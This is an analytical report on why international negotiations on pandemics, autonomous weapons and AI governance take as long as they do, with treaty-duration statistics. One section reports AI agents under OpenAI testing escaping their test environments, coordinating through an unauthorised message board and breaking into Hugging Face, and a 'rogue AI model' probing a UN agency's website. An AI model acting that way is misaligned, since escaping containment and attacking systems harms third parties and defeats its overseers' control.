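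Timing also helped, because governments finished the amendments before the United States changed its position. The new US administration then rejected them, as did a few other countries, according to South Centre (2025). The amendments became binding on all other countries on schedule through tacit acceptance.

The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which would also trigger the agreement's requirement that manufacturers set aside 20% of their production. If a pandemic began tomorrow, the WHO could declare the emergency, but no company would have to provide anything under the agreement.

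### Was the accord quick?

The pandemic accord took 41 months to adopt, which is fairly quick for a treaty. The Paris Agreement took 48 months and the High Seas Treaty 96, though the Kyoto Protocol took only 32. The pandemic negotiators also had to contend with wars and the departure of the WHO's largest donor.

Moving faster would also have made it harder for small delegations to participate. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said on the podcast summarised by Health Policy Watch that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might send one or two. Small delegations kept up by dividing the work and agreeing on common positions, which takes time. Amprou defends the compromise, arguing that a less ambitious agreement is better than none because governments can build on it later.

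The 41-month figure arguably understates how long the accord has taken, because governments had still not solved the hardest problem by then. If they adopt the annex on schedule in May 2027, the text will have taken 65 months to complete, more than twice the 29 months they first allowed.

Governments also deferred the hardest question in the climate convention, but states could join the convention and start reporting their emissions while they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. The pandemic agreement has no parties, and until it enters into force the Assembly can only urge governments to follow it.

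## Why have talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty in 13 years?

Unlike the pandemic negotiations, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced an agreed text. Governments took up the subject in November 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and 13 years later they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

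Several of the states that make autonomous weapons want to keep developing them, and the CCW's consensus rule has let them block the other parties from starting work on a binding protocol. Otherwise, the CCW should be able to make such rules quickly. It is a framework convention from 1980, and its parties can add a protocol on each new kind of weapon, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers after less than two years of preparation.

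### From discussing to drafting

The parties have set their experts five successive tasks, each a little closer to writing a text.

| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Discuss the subject at informal meetings |
| December 2016 | Discuss it in a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) |
| December 2021 | Consider proposals and possible measures |
| November 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, with its legal nature left open |
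| November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument, with its legal nature left open |

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is open to every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), finished its first session on 17 November 2017. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, archives the conclusions from that week in *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

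In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these principles the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not legally binding, and they leave open how much control a person must have over a particular strike, which governments are still arguing about.

Many governments wanted the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, to open treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia, India and others refused, and the Group of Governmental Experts went on considering proposals. The parties did not ask it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" until November 2023 (United Nations, 2025). The experts therefore had to draft clauses without knowing whether they would end up in a treaty or a declaration.

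The group's Dutch chair said in a briefing that this was its first three-year mandate and that the parties had asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It finished on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of the chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had little time together. It met for two weeks in 2022, according to its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), and for two weeks again in 2026. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the annual meeting of all the parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

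It is hard to say what date to count from. The CCW's mandate dates from November 2023 at the earliest, when the parties first asked for elements of an instrument, but a strict reader could date it to November 2026. Counting from the first date gives 37 months so far, and counting from the second gives one. Both counts leave out at least ten years in which the parties could not agree to draft anything. The High Seas Treaty spent about as long in discussions before its mandate.

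### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of that year. Governments had three competing plans but adopted a different one.

| Plan | Intended result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft of a binding protocol | 25 days of negotiation, draft in 2027 |
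| Elmer Schialer of Peru, as committee chair | Draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding agreement | Five years |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument, with its legal form undecided | 2027 and 2028 |

Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament diplomacy in a newsletter, describes the first two plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes the American plan.

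For a while it seemed the parties might not discuss any of them. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting an agenda, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. Russia would accept the agenda only if observer organisations, including the EU and campaign groups, spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken these terms, the whole slot would have to end.

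Russia's target was the EU, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the terms amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to the terms, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty. Russia also blocked the agenda when the review conference opened. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

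On the last night, delegates argued over a few words in the final report until shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Russia refused to accept "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The GGE will work on the text through 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The parties must choose between the two by consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

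Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told reporters that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Other negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function (*Killer robots*, 2026). But Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

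The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But under the CCW, a protocol enters into force only six months after the twentieth state consents to be bound by it. The last two new protocols took 33 and 36 months from adoption to entry into force. If the parties adopted a binding protocol in November 2028 and ratified it at that pace, it would take effect in the second half of 2031, nearly 18 years after the first decision to discuss the subject.

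### How many states wanted binding rules?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. It titled its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same count slightly more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Reuters put the number at around 100.

More states supported the idea of a treaty than were prepared to start writing one from the GGE's draft. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on that basis, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties.

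Support appears even wider at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold. In December 2024, the Assembly had passed a similar resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But countries can vote for these resolutions without committing to support a treaty. The United States voted for the first one, in 2023, while opposing binding rules in Geneva.

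Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding option. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent if it expects another to object, so more governments probably oppose the option than say so openly.

### What the consensus rule explains

A quarrel over the EU's speaking time could hold up a conference on weapons because the CCW's parties do not settle even procedural disputes by a vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". A state can therefore demand a concession in return for letting a meeting begin.

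It also explains why the mandate omits the word "negotiate". Around 100 states favour binding rules, so a majority vote would probably have opened negotiations in 2026. Russia and the United States might still not have joined the resulting treaty, and changing the CCW's voting rule would not have given either of them a reason to.

### The dispute over human control

Governments have also disagreed about what they would be regulating. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Even this description came with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

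The definition's wording matters because armed forces have used some automatic weapons for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a human might react too slowly. A broad definition covers the Phalanx, so the drafters must write rules that allow it. A narrow definition leaves it out, but may also leave out a drone whose operator chooses a type of target and lets the software find one.

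The second difficulty is how much human control to require. Some governments want to prohibit any system that does not allow "meaningful human control". The GGE also uses a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which an operator might supervise a missile-defence gun at sea much less closely than a drone over a city. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants at an informal consultation in January 2026 complained that the latest draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems altogether.

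The wording reflects a disagreement over whether new law is necessary. Russia says the law of war already governs these weapons. Most participating governments reply that it was not written for machines that choose targets. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK in proposing "Principles and Good Practices", which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

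The difficulty of these questions explains some of the delay before 2026, but it does not explain the November result well. The GGE had adopted its report by consensus eleven weeks earlier, so the parties had an agreed basis for further work. They may have agreed more easily because nobody had yet said the text would be binding. But Russia's final objection was to the word "negotiate", which concerns whether to make law at all.

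### Military interests

Russia, the United States and Israel are big arms producers that have been at war or close to it during the talks. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop autonomous weapons. Russia came close to saying so itself in a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, arguing that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

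Russia and the United States did not want the seven-country group's protocol, and more negotiating days would not have changed that. The diplomats produced a report on time for the conference, and the group had a plan to finish a draft in 25 working days. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "diplomats are very slow", but this understates the responsibility of the governments that instruct them.

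Military interest seems the most important of the three causes. The consensus rule let a few governments block a treaty, and they could cite the unsettled definitions as respectable reasons for doing so. Both obstacles would have mattered less if the main producers of these weapons had wanted a treaty.

### What the CCW did faster

The CCW's earlier record supports this view, because its parties have made new law quickly under the same consensus practice.

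| CCW talks | Start | Adoption | Entry into force | Time to adoption (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (Protocol IV) | December 1993 | October 1995 | July 1998 | 22 | 55 |
| Explosive remnants of war (Protocol V) | December 2002 | November 2003 | November 2006 | 11 | 47 |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2023 | None | None | None after 37 | None |

The start date for lasers is approximate. The 22 months are counted from December 1993, when the General Assembly welcomed a request for the CCW's first review conference, which was mainly about landmines. This leaves out some earlier work, since Sweden had been raising the subject of lasers since the 1980s and the Red Cross had held expert meetings on them.

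The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, but not lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies could therefore accept the ban and keep the lasers they relied on. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could have blinded people, but the Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995, the month the parties adopted the protocol. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser, which the ban covered, but no major army had built its tactics around such a weapon.

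Drafters would struggle to separate autonomous weapons so neatly. Autonomy often depends on software, so a remotely controlled drone may be able to choose its own targets after an update. The CCW also had fewer than half as many parties in 1995 as it has now. That may have made agreement easier, although the states with the strongest objections today, including Russia and the United States, had already joined.

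The CCW's Protocol V, a binding treaty from 2003, requires parties to clear unexploded shells and bombs after a war, and to record what they fired and share that information. It does not restrict the use of any weapon during the fighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That claim is wrong if it means any new law, because Protocol V is one.

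The Guardian is very nearly right if "regulating weapons" means limiting which weapons armies may use and how. The parties last adopted new limits of that kind in May 1996, in the amended protocol on landmines. In 2001 they extended the convention's existing restrictions to civil wars. Talks on anti-vehicle mines ended without agreement in 2006, and so did talks on cluster munitions in 2011. By then, other states had banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty.

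Protocol V took only 11 months to negotiate, but it requires armies to clean up after using their weapons, not to give any up. The parties have not agreed to ban a new category of weapon since blinding lasers.

### What changed on the battlefield

The informal talks in 2014 were largely about weapons that governments might build one day. By August 2026, the ICRC was calling autonomous weapons "already a reality" and warning of their rapid spread. Reuters reported growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

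It is not clear how common autonomous weapons are. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some conflicts, but the agency added that they had not been rolled out widely. Outside observers often cannot tell whether a person or the software chose a drone's target. Governments may still have time to set limits before most armies depend on these weapons, but it is too late to ban them before they reach the battlefield, as governments did with blinding lasers.

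## How far have international talks on AI got?

Governments have adopted one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, but it exempts national security and most of what private companies do. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where all its members discuss the subject. Neither has a mandate to negotiate binding rules, nor do the international AI summits or the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may still lead to a binding protocol, but it would cover only weapons.

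| Process | Counted from | Result so far | Months to that result | Mandate to negotiate binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | Treaty adopted in May 2024 | 25 | Yes, now completed |
| UN panel and Dialogue | September 2024 | Founding resolution in August 2025; first Dialogue in July 2026 | 11 and 22 | No |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Non-binding declarations | Not applicable | No |
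| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Agreement to set up an incident channel | Not applicable | No |

Only the convention's time to adoption can be compared with those of the other treaties. It took 25 months, less than the Kyoto Protocol or the pandemic agreement.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, and countries elsewhere can join its treaties. In September 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a legal framework. A second committee began negotiating an AI treaty in spring 2022. Measuring the process from the creation of the first committee, instead of from the start of negotiations, would add 31 months.

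Serious bargaining took up only about a year of the 25 months. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews, found that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022. The EU was still writing its own AI law, the AI Act, and the officials wanted negotiating instructions from its member states first. They received those instructions that November, and serious bargaining started in spring 2023.

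The governments moved quickly because they accepted a treaty that demanded fairly little of them. American officials did not want to get ahead of Congress, which was still debating domestic rules, so they pushed for a treaty that covered only governments' own use of AI. Canada, Japan and the UK also wanted flexibility over private companies. The European Commission and many EU governments gave way because they wanted as many countries as possible to join. They gave up little by doing so, since the AI Act would apply in the EU anyway. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become little more than a declaration of principles.

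Under the final text, states must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies, but they can use their own measures instead of applying the convention's duties. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that used AI to automate its own research might therefore escape most of the convention's duties.

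The United States was an observer without a vote, so the Council of Europe's members could have adopted stricter rules over American objections. But they wanted the United States to join, and Hoxtell found that it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The United States, the UK and the EU all signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the talks.

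The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. It was still not in force in November 2025, 18 months after adoption, so the whole process, including the time before adoption, will take at least 43 months.

### The UN panel and Dialogue

The UN's work on AI began with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding statement that governments adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies the Compact had called for, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution is not binding either, as BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes.

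The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN members could take part. The six months of consultations before it drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and computers to develop AI. Most of the other groups consulted put safety first. A treaty that only limited dangerous systems would therefore not give many governments what they most want from the UN.

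The meeting produced proposals and a discussion of the evidence, but no rules. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a child safety pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed economic growth and AI adoption. Two weeks later, Brookings, the think tank that published the briefing, held a private discussion at which several participants called the outcome a glass half full. More than one saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

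The panel has 40 members and presented its first report at the Dialogue. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The report also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, capacity grew eight- to 40-fold from the adoption of the Compact to the first Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

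The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. To negotiate a treaty through the Dialogue, governments would have to extend it beyond that session and give it a new task.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China and the EU endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 also ended with a non-binding declaration, but the United States and the UK refused to sign it. The next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, produced another declaration.

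The Paris summit showed that even a voluntary text can fail to win the support of the most important government, the United States. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States had endorsed international AI principles in Trump's first term and backed both the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe treaty under Biden. Its position changed within months of Trump's return to office.

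### What the United States and China want

The United States now opposes international regulation of AI. In September 2025 it rejected any central international authority over AI and said countries should keep control of their own policies (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Trump again objected to global rules at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

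China presents itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI and is also building its own organisation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. That is quick, but participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They saw the launch as mostly for show, without clear commitments.

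China's support for cooperation may not extend to inspections. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that Beijing cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and training methods. None of the current UN talks has tested this, because no one there is negotiating inspections.

The US and Chinese governments have found it easier to deal with each other. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China announced an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

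Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the talks would also cover methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

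After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because a person can be "involved" by approving a list of targets they have barely read.

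### Did the Hugging Face break-in speed up diplomacy?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Euronews covered the break-in on 22 July in *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026). The Dialogue had ended two weeks before that, so the break-in is a useful test of how UN diplomacy responds to a shock.

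The break-in clearly affected what the UN discussed. The scientific panel had planned short reports on the environment, child safety and how well governance works, but it devoted its first one to the break-in and published it on 21 September. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that three conditions for losing control had coincided: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

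Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, invited Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to speak. He told the Council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the attack (Stanciuc, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wanted rapid reporting.

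UN Trade and Development then revealed that OpenAI had told it about another incident, in which a "rogue AI model" targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. The activity did not disrupt the service or expose confidential information. The agency called for mandatory incident reporting (Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026)).

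Leaders of more than 20 countries went further that week and called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China were not among them (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

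Russia told the Security Council that any dialogue on AI must be based on consensus and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). If governments accepted the consensus requirement, Russia could block a mandate for an AI treaty, much as it blocked the word "negotiate" in the weapons talks.

The US–China incident channel is the best candidate for a faster diplomatic result. The two governments announced it about nine weeks after news of the break-in. But the published text does not mention Hugging Face, and AI was one subject at a three-day summit that also covered trade, Iran and military communications. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The break-in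 may have helped, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the agreement.

The Security Council discussed technology again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts as technology changes quickly. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security had met for the first time six days earlier, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Guterres asked for common safety baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a multilateral framework for managing their risks. India called for human oversight when armed forces use AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

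The Security Council can, without consensus, pass a resolution that binds every UN member, provided nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could block binding rules on AI there too.

The break-in has so far changed the agenda much more than it has changed the negotiating mandates. It may be too early to expect more. Governments opened the pandemic talks 21 months after the WHO declared a pandemic, and less than five months have passed since the break-in, which did far less damage than the pandemic.

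### National interests or a coordination failure?

Chatham House doubts that the UN can govern AI well by consensus. It warns that states may weaken agreements until everyone can accept them, a criticism others have already made of the Global Digital Compact. It also argues that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. A lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than cooperating.

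Chatham House lists consensus as one of several obstacles and puts the rivalry between the United States and China first. Leicht develops the point about rivalry in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay written before the break-in. He argues that the main powers don't have enough reason to want an agreement. He therefore objects to treating AI governance as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough negotiator could find an agreement that all governments would accept.

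The United States hosts most of the leading developers and can regulate them at home, so it needs little from other countries. Verification could expose both American and Chinese commercial and military secrets. Middle powers have more reason to want international rules, but they have little leverage, and the great powers may suspect them of trying to catch up.

Leicht also argues that a slowly negotiated agreement can go out of date before anyone signs it, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters. An agreement that officials negotiate as consumer protection may fall apart when their leaders decide that AI is really about jobs or national security. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law and nearly failed once AI became politically important.

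He instead expects governments to make narrow deals in response to events, often in crisis meetings between leaders. He compares these deals to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States accepted when an arms race no longer suited them. Hurried agreements can be bad, so he wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals in advance.

Events in 2026 fit much of this account. The United States rejected global rules while accepting a limited channel with China, and the more than 20 countries that wanted binding measures could not persuade either power to support them. The Council of Europe convention is a partial counterexample, because governments wrote it before any major AI crisis, but they reached agreement by exempting the activities that the great powers most wanted to protect. Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic about awareness. He thought a wake-up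 call was becoming less likely, yet 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

Supporters of the UN track can answer that governments' interests depend partly on what they believe about the risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council in November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, which they should use to build cooperation. Leicht himself wants governments to share a basic understanding of AI before a crisis, and the panel is well placed to provide that understanding.

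The two approaches could also work together. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that states start with narrow agreements all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The UN could help many countries adopt such rules after the United States and China had accepted them. The panel's evidence might persuade a hesitant government to join, but is less likely to persuade one that understands the risk and still prefers to stay ahead.

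## How long do treaties usually take?

Governments usually sign a multilateral treaty about three years after someone first proposes it in writing, judging by a large sample of treaties made since 1945. The Kyoto Protocol and the pandemic agreement took fairly close to three years, but the High Seas Treaty took far longer. The average also leaves out the many negotiations that never produce a treaty.

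### Guest's five groups of treaties

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, wanted a starting point for forecasting how long the United States and China would need to sign an agreement on dangerous AI training. Guest weighted five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that might resemble a new one.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × time |
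|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer states | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
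| Weighted mean | 100% | | 4.54 |

The weighted mean is about 4.5 years. Guest's choice of weights hardly affects it, since equal weights would give 4.6. Including the safeguards agreements affects it much more, because they have 20% of the weight but contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years. Without them, the weighted mean of the other four classes is 3.3 years.

There is good reason to leave out the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons. These agreements let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Guest's footnotes show that the 9.4 years run from the date a state joined the treaty to the date its safeguards agreement entered into force, while the other four classes end at signature. The treaty allows 18 months from the start of talks, and the IAEA has offered a standard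 text since the early 1970s, so the average is probably long more because governments were in no hurry than because they bargained hard.

The better figure for the time to signature is 3.3 years. But the safeguards agreements are still relevant to an AI treaty that needs inspectors. Governments made them after joining the main treaty, so any similar delay should be added to the 3.3 years rather than averaged with it.

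Half of the weight in Guest's analysis comes from a single dataset, by the political scientist Nicole Simonelli, because the security agreements in the last class are a subset of the multilateral agreements in the class above. Guest acknowledges that this overlap makes the times look less varied than they are. Guest also corrected the table after publishing it, because it first gave the longest time in each class instead of the mean.

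Simonelli starts counting at the first written proposal, which usually comes before the mandate. A group of small island states proposed a draft climate protocol in September 1994, seven months before governments agreed to negotiate one. Counted this way, the Kyoto Protocol took 39 months to adopt instead of 32. The famous cases are therefore somewhat slower relative to her average than they first appear.

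A signed treaty must still be ratified before it takes effect. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* gives the delay between agreement and entry into force for 50 treaties. For 29 treaties on intellectual property, the mean was 4.1 years and the median 3.6. For the 21 others, the mean was 3.4 years but the median only 1.9, because a few very slow treaties pulled up the mean. The intellectual property treaties took longer even though they typically needed only five ratifications, while the others typically needed 20. A low threshold evidently does little to speed up a treaty if governments don't care much about joining.

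### What makes talks longer

Simonelli's data come from *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006), which records, for 170 agreements on several subjects, how long the talks lasted, how many states were involved and who made the first proposal.

In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) then used 168 agreements to test what affects the length of talks. Talks ran longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal for a security agreement, but shorter when it did so on other subjects. Governments may resent an outside body's draft more when their security is at stake. Organisations may also tend to take up the security problems that governments have already found too hard.

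Trade agreements allow finer tests because governments have signed hundreds of them. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They used a standard statistical model of waiting times:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks still running at time t reach a deal, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the number of countries, and its β measures how much that feature speeds up or slows down the talks. A negative β means slower talks.

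Moser and Rose estimated a β of −0.642 for the natural logarithm of the number of countries. Doubling the number of countries therefore multiplies the rate of reaching a deal by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64, which makes a deal roughly 36% less likely in any short period. Talks between countries in different regions reached a deal at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

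This formula doesn't suit United Nations negotiations. Under it, going from two countries to 190 would cut the rate by about 95%, yet well over 100 governments negotiated the climate convention in 17 months. Universal talks differ from trade talks in ways other than size, and many small states negotiate through blocs.

Moser and Rose studied the global trade rounds, which had become much slower. The first round, in 1947, took 23 countries six months. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, took 123 countries 91 months. Governments opened the Doha Round in 2001 and have never completed it. Moser and Rose write that the rounds grew consistently longer as more countries took part, but their table contains exceptions. In 1951, 38 countries finished a round in seven months, while a round a few years later took 26 countries 16 months. The later rounds also covered harder subjects, including services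 and patents, so the number of countries alone doesn't explain the delay.

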